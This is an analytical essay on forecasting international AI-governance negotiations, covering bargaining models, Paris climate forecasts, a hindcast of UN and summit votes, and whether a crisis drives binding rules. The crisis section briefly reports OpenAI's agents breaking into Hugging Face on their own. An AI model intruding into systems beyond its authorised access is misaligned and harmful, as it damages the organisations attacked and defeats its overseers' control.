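### Bueno de Mesquita's model

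Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, a political scientist at New York University, has built some of the best-known models for predicting negotiations. They use expert ratings of each state's position, salience and influence. The simplest way to combine these is a weighted average:

predicted outcome = sum of (influence × salience × position) ÷ sum of (influence × salience)

Suppose three invented states are negotiating over mandatory testing, on a scale from 0 (voluntary) to 100 (no release without a pass).

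| State | Position | Salience | Influence | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology leader | 20 | 90 | 100 | 9,000 |
| Its ally | 60 | 50 | 80 | 4,000 |
| Small state | 90 | 80 | 20 | 1,600 |

The weighted average is about 39, compared with 57 if all three counted equally. If the leader cared much less about testing, and the leader's salience fell to 30, the prediction would rise to 52 without anyone changing position.

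Bueno de Mesquita's newer model, the Predictioneer's Game, adds bargaining and threats. One state can propose that another change its position, and the other accepts or makes a counter-proposal. The first then offers a compromise or tries coercion. A coerced state can retaliate or give in. Neither state knows whether the other prefers talks to threats, or whether it would back down under pressure, and both revise their guesses over the rounds. Each pair plays twice, with a different state moving first, so a negotiation among 16 states needs 240 games per round. The talks end when the average state expects to lose by continuing, or when a state with a veto would rather stop.

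*Predicting Paris* (Sprinz, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, 2016) states that this model and its predecessors have predicted outcomes accurately "over ninety percent of the time". It refers to hundreds of published applications and many more confidential ones.

There are good reasons to doubt this figure. Outsiders cannot check confidential forecasts, and a consultant may be more likely to publish the successful ones. "Accurate" could mean predicting the exact outcome or merely the right side of a dispute, which is much easier. The claim also has no baseline. If most governments in a dispute get roughly what they got last time, a forecaster with no model could score well too. Sprinz and colleagues cite a supporting article from 1996, which can only be evidence about the older versions.

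The quality of the expert ratings also makes the model hard to test, because experts who can say what each state wants, how much it cares and how much power it has already know most of what they need to predict the outcome. A fair test has to show that the model predicts better than those experts do on their own.

### The comparison on EU decisions

In *The European Union Decides*, Robert Thomson and his colleagues gave several models the same expert ratings for 162 disputed issues in 66 legislative proposals, then compared the models' forecasts with the laws that the EU passed. Christopher Achen wrote the chapter on the models' accuracy.

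The weighted average did at least as well as the more elaborate models. Models based mainly on the EU's formal procedures did worst, possibly because researchers misjudged how much governments would mind having no agreement. These results suggest that an analyst of AI talks would usually gain more by spending money on better ratings than on a more complicated model.

The finding may not fully apply to negotiations on frontier AI. EU governments negotiate with each other constantly and will need each other's votes again, which encourages compromise. But a government that dislikes a declaration on frontier AI can decline to sign it.

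Bueno de Mesquita tested his newer model on EU data himself and found that it outperformed competing models in most tests. It did best on disputes that most resembled the competitive and potentially coercive politics he designed it for. If that pattern is real, the model should be more useful for predicting US-Chinese bargaining over chips than for predicting a General Assembly resolution.

A model may predict an outcome accurately but be wrong about which governments moved to produce it. *Bargaining in the European Union* (Arregui, Stokman and Thomson, 2004) pointed out that researchers had tested these models only on final decisions, although the models work by simulating how each government's position shifts. A model could correctly predict a compromise but simulate France giving way when in fact Germany did. This matters for coalitions, where the analyst wants to know which governments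 will move.

A model that predicts outcomes accurately can also mislead readers about who has power. *Bargaining power in the European Union* (Schneider, Finke and Bailer) distinguishes power from luck in comparing models on 66 EU decisions. A state may get what it wants because it pushed for it, or because the others happened to want the same thing. India, for example, might be pleased with a UN text on access to AI that would have been the same if India had stayed silent.

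### The forecasts for the 2015 Paris climate talks

The climate talks of December 2015 are a closer comparison than EU legislation, because nearly 200 governments had to agree without a vote. Sprinz and colleagues identified 13 disputed issues, such as who should pay for climate finance, and gave each a scale from 0 to 100. They rated the positions of 16 countries and blocs from 185 documents and interviews with negotiators. In September 2015 they asked 104 experts to predict the result on each issue, and 38 did.

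One study tested the Predictioneer's Game against the Exchange Model, in which states trade concessions. If one state cares most about money and another about inspections, each gives way on the issue it cares less about. The study ran the Exchange Model twice, once allowing trades between any two issues and once only between related ones.

| Forecast | Average error, in points | Issues with an error of 10 points or less |
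|---|---|---|
| Average of the 38 experts | 14.9 | 6 of 13 |
| Typical individual expert | 20.8 | 1 of 13 |
| Exchange Model, any issues | 24.4 | 0 of 13 |
| Exchange Model, related issues | 18.6 | 2 of 13 |
| Predictioneer's Game | 19.5 | 4 of 13 |
| Guessing 50 every time | 18.8 | 4 of 13 |

The last row is a baseline that guesses the middle of every scale. Sprinz and colleagues did not report it, but it can be calculated from their published outcomes. It would have done slightly better than the Predictioneer's Game and about as well as the better version of the Exchange Model. The experts' average had a lower overall error than the baseline, but it was closer on only six of the 13 issues, worse on six and tied on one. With so few issues, chance could explain most of these differences.

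Guessing the middle of the scale is a strong baseline partly because researchers build the scales around the proposals under discussion, and compromises often fall between those proposals. The same would be true of a scale for AI testing, so an analyst who built one should publish the result of guessing 50 alongside any forecast.

Using only an online survey, Sprinz and colleagues found that the experts' average was almost six points more accurate than the typical individual expert. The size of that gain is more useful than the result they emphasise, that the average was more accurate on all 13 issues. Averaging cannot do worse than the typical individual on this measure, because errors in opposite directions cancel out.

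The models predicted the agreement's emissions goal for 2100 much more accurately than the experts did. The experts' average forecast was 33, the three models' forecasts ranged from 85 to 91, and the researchers coded the actual result as 80. Many experts may have shared a pessimism that did not affect the models. The models' accuracy may also have been luck, since neither Brazil nor China had taken a clear position on that goal.

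What the governments had agreed was surprisingly difficult to establish. Six independent experts scored the final texts, and their answers differed by more than 20 points on eight of the 13 issues. The researchers then coded the outcomes themselves. A negotiator told them that much of a follow-up conference in Bonn was spent working out what the Paris texts meant. When experts disagree this much about the result, a difference of one or two points between models means very little. An analyst scoring a forecast about Trump's "joint guardrails" would have even less information.

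Vague forecasts are also hard to evaluate. Before the Paris talks, Sprinz and Bueno de Mesquita (2015) wrote in *Predicting Paris*, an earlier paper with the same main title, that an agreement by the end of the year or shortly afterwards "may indeed be feasible". Governments did reach one. But nobody can calculate a Brier score for a forecast without a probability, and this one would have been just as defensible if the talks had failed.

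There is less evidence on blocking, but it includes a good prediction. Before the 2009 Copenhagen climate talks, Frans Stokman used the Exchange Model to identify two issues that would prevent a comprehensive deal: whether a new treaty would extend the Kyoto Protocol, and whether developing countries would have to make verifiable emissions cuts. Sprinz and colleagues report that both issues did prevent such a deal, though Stokman is one of their co-authors.

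The Exchange Model can find possible blockers because a trade between two states also affects the rest. If an important state loses more from other states' trades than it gains from all the trades together, it has a reason to oppose the whole package. For example, a deal that exchanged American chips for Chinese inspections might anger a third country that had hoped to sell China its own chips. However, the model assumes that every state knows the others' positions, priorities and influence. This assumption fits AI talks poorly, because China has not said whether it would accept a cap.

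### Predicting who takes part

A state must take part before it can join a coalition. In the General Assembly's February 2026 vote on the scientific panel, 72 of the 193 members neither voted nor abstained.

Surasky (2025), in *Politics, Technology, and Trade*, tried to predict which states take an active part in UN talks on AI. He scored each state's participation in two General Assembly resolutions, one on safe and trustworthy AI for sustainable development and one on military AI. A state scored 1 for presenting a draft, 0.5 for co-sponsoring it, 0.25 for adding its name at adoption and 0 for none of these. He combined the scores and divided the states into those that barely participated and those that participated more.

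His predictors covered digitalisation, online government services, readiness for AI, democracy and the rule of law. They also included trade dependence on the United States, China and the EU, and membership of groups such as the G77, BRICS and the G20. A decision tree, which sorts states by a series of yes-or-no questions, put 77.6 percent of them in the right group. A random forest, which combines many such trees, classified 74.1 percent correctly, and a tree using only the trade figures classified 62 percent correctly. Digital capacity and strong institutions mattered most, while trade and bloc membership added little.

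These percentages are hard to judge because Surasky does not report how many states were in each group. If 70 percent of states barely participated, a forecaster who put every state in that group would be right 70 percent of the time. He also does not say whether he tested the models on states he had not used to build them. With many predictors and only 193 states, a model can fit quirks in the data that will not recur. The analysis appeared on a blog without peer review, but Surasky published the dataset, so others can check his work.

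The models also predict whether a state participates, not which position it takes. The United States was an active participant in 2024, when it presented the resolution on trustworthy AI, but two years later it voted against the scientific panel. Still, the central finding is plausible, since a small foreign ministry with no AI specialist may miss a vote no matter how much its government fears the technology.

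### A hindcast of three AI events

A hindcast tests a prediction method on past events, using only what was known beforehand. The hindcast below is a rough illustration, because whoever writes the rules for a hindcast already knows the results. It covers five governments and three events: the February 2025 statement from the Paris AI summit, the vote on the scientific panel and the Call for Control.

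The threat-based map predicts that a government will support any text that addresses a danger it has named, unless the text threatens something it has said it fears losing. The map uses only what a government had said at least three months before the event, since researchers need time to collect and code documents. The baseline predicts that each government will repeat its position on the last comparable text, which is the Seoul ministerial statement for the first event, the resolution creating the panel for the second, and the panel vote for the third. In the panel vote, "support" means only that a government neither voted against the list of members nor abstained.

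| Government | Paris statement, February 2025 | Panel vote, February 2026 | Call for Control, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Both wrong | Map right, baseline wrong | Both right |
| China | Map right, baseline wrong | Both right | Both wrong |
| EU | Both right | Both right | Both right |
| Britain | Both wrong | Both right | Both wrong |
| India | Both right | Both right | Both wrong |
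| **Map correct** | **3 of 5** | **5 of 5** | **2 of 5** |
| **Baseline correct** | **2 of 5** | **4 of 5** | **2 of 5** |

*The Paris statement.* By November 2024, all five had warned at Bletchley of catastrophic harm from frontier AI, so the map predicts that all five would sign. Trump had just won the US election, but the American documents still came from the Biden administration. An analyst who updated the map after Trump took office would probably have got the United States right, but would still have got Britain wrong. The rule doesn't account for whether a text does enough about a danger to satisfy a government that fears it, and Britain complained that the Paris statement did not do enough.

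In August 2025 the United States let the resolution creating the panel pass. At the same meeting it cast the only vote against another text, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, so reluctance to vote alone does not fully explain why it let this one through. A month later, Trump's science adviser rejected global governance of AI, and that was enough for the map to predict American opposition. The following February, the American delegate called the panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence".

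The Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, along with Russia and China, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). A map based on general alignment with Washington would therefore have predicted the vote poorly. The threat-based map was right about all five governments, but it would have missed Paraguay, which joined the United States in voting no, and Tunisia and Ukraine, which abstained. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to a Russian nominee with links to a state-owned bank, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026), and no measure of how much Ukraine fears AI would have predicted that objection.

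Accuracy alone can be misleading. The baseline, which predicted that no state in the Assembly would object, was wrong about only four of 193, but one of those four was the leading AI power.

The map predicts that China, Britain and India would sign the Call for Control, but none did. It predicts this because, by June 2026, China had called for human control of AI and a larger role for the UN, Britain had built an institute to test frontier models, and India wanted wider access to expertise, which the Call promises. The map leaves out who drafted the text, whom the Finnish and Norwegian leaders telephoned, and whether a government preferred to save its support for its own plan.

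The map was right 10 times out of 15 and the baseline 8 times. If each prediction had carried 80 percent confidence, the map's average Brier score would be 0.24 and the baseline's 0.32. Assigning 50 percent to every prediction would have scored 0.25, barely worse than the map. A small change to the rule could also have altered the result. If the rule had been that countries worried mainly about exclusion stay out of safety texts, the map would have been right about India and the Call.

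Threat perception looks like a better guide when more countries are checked. Of the 28 countries that recognised frontier AI risks at Bletchley, ten signed the Call, or 36 percent. Of the UN's other 165 members, ten signed as well, or 6 percent. A country that had acknowledged the danger was therefore about six times as likely to sign. But Britain chose whom to invite to Bletchley, and may have favoured countries with the diplomats and experts to take part in such initiatives anyway. The association is also too weak for yes-or-no predictions. Predicting that only the Bletchley countries would sign would have produced 28 mistakes, compared with 20 for predicting no signatures at all.

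### What changes faster than the maps

Less than nine months passed between the American signature in Seoul and the American refusal in Paris. A map that researchers update once a year can easily miss a change like this. Elections have the advantage of usually being scheduled, so a forecaster can prepare for both results:

chance of signing = chance that A wins × chance that A signs + chance that B wins × chance that B signs

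If two candidates are equally likely to win an election, and one has a 90 percent chance of signing an agreement while the other has a 10 percent chance, the forecast before the election is 50 percent. It should change to 90 or 10 percent once the winner is known. A map that places the country halfway between the two candidates, as a mild supporter, would not describe either possible government.

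Policy changes prompted by new capabilities are harder to anticipate. The United States imposed the access controls of June 2026 apparently because of worry about one Anthropic model's ability to find software flaws, and the controls lasted only 18 days. Maps drawn in May and July would not have shown that the United States had briefly been willing to cut off its allies.

Analysts could update a map after an event such as an election, a serious incident or the release of a much more capable model. Instead of recoding every national strategy each time, they could reread a few governments' latest statements on one measure, which would be quicker and would probably improve the forecast more. They should keep the older ratings for comparison, because a government may soon abandon statements it makes during a tense week.

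### Does it take a crisis?

Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (March 2026) argues that rapid progress towards global AI governance may become politically feasible only in a crisis, when the consequences of inaction become too serious to ignore. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face four months later, which allows a partial test of this claim.

The Chernobyl disaster is a strong example for the argument. Reactor 4 exploded in April 1986. By September, governments had adopted a convention requiring states to report nuclear accidents that could affect other countries, and it entered into force in October. Its reporting requirement closely resembles the incident alerts now under discussion for AI.

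The summer's incidents also led governments to act quickly. The Call for Control came 67 days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, and DCNews reported that the Call's initiators cited the attack to show why action was urgent. The United States and China announced their alert channel three days after the Call. In November, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) referred to the urgency of achieving "tangible and immediate results" in incident reporting, risk management and verification.

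All of these initiatives include some form of incident reporting, whereas the 2025 Paris statement was mostly about access and concentrated markets. The difference suggests that the incidents changed what governments feared, but it is not conclusive, because governments were already discussing reporting and testing in 2023 and 2024. The Paris Call lists five efforts it builds on, three of which began before the hack.

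The incidents did much less to make governments accept binding rules. Neither the Call for Control nor the Paris Call imposes any, and the United States and China signed neither. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026) reports that the Paris Call contains no shared limits on risk and that the French safety group CeSIA complained it lacked teeth. In September 2025, an earlier campaign, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, asked governments to agree on binding limits by the end of 2026. The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026) found no such agreement with four months left, and the two calls that followed did not produce one.

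Governments also interpreted the same incidents through policies they already had. In October, 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international oversight body. They also wanted a register of serious incidents and independently supervised tests in which developers isolate models from outside networks. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, replied that the AI Act already gave enough protection. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, was discussing an international council on technological stability. The Russian report *400 учёных потребовали международного надзора за продвинутыми ИИ-моделями* (2026) also quotes the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who considered the incidents engineering failures, not evidence of an existential threat.

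A supporter of the crisis argument can reasonably reply that July's events were too small to count, since nobody died and the stolen data were limited. But this reply makes the argument hard to test, because supporters could then explain any failure to agree by saying the crisis had not been bad enough.

Governments have also made some progress without a crisis. The Council of Europe completed a binding treaty in 2024, and the UN created its scientific panel in 2025, both before the first widely known case of AI agents breaking into another company on their own. SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, found that efforts on AI and international security grew broader and deeper during 2025. But the treaty exempts national security, and the panel cannot make rules. These examples do not refute Chatham House's claim, which concerns rapid global progress.

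A worse crisis could also divide governments if one blamed another, as RAND's exercises suggested. After Chernobyl, everyone soon knew whose reactor had exploded and that nobody had attacked it. After an AI accident, investigators might need weeks to establish whose system had failed and whether it had been attacked, and governments would have to choose a response before they knew.

Forecasters could make the crisis argument testable by defining its terms now. They might count an AI accident as a crisis if it killed at least ten people or cut off power to a million homes for a day. They could then publish a probability that, within a year of a crisis, the United States and China would both accept a binding duty to report such accidents. They could give separate figures for a crisis that one country blamed on the other and a crisis that both considered an accident.
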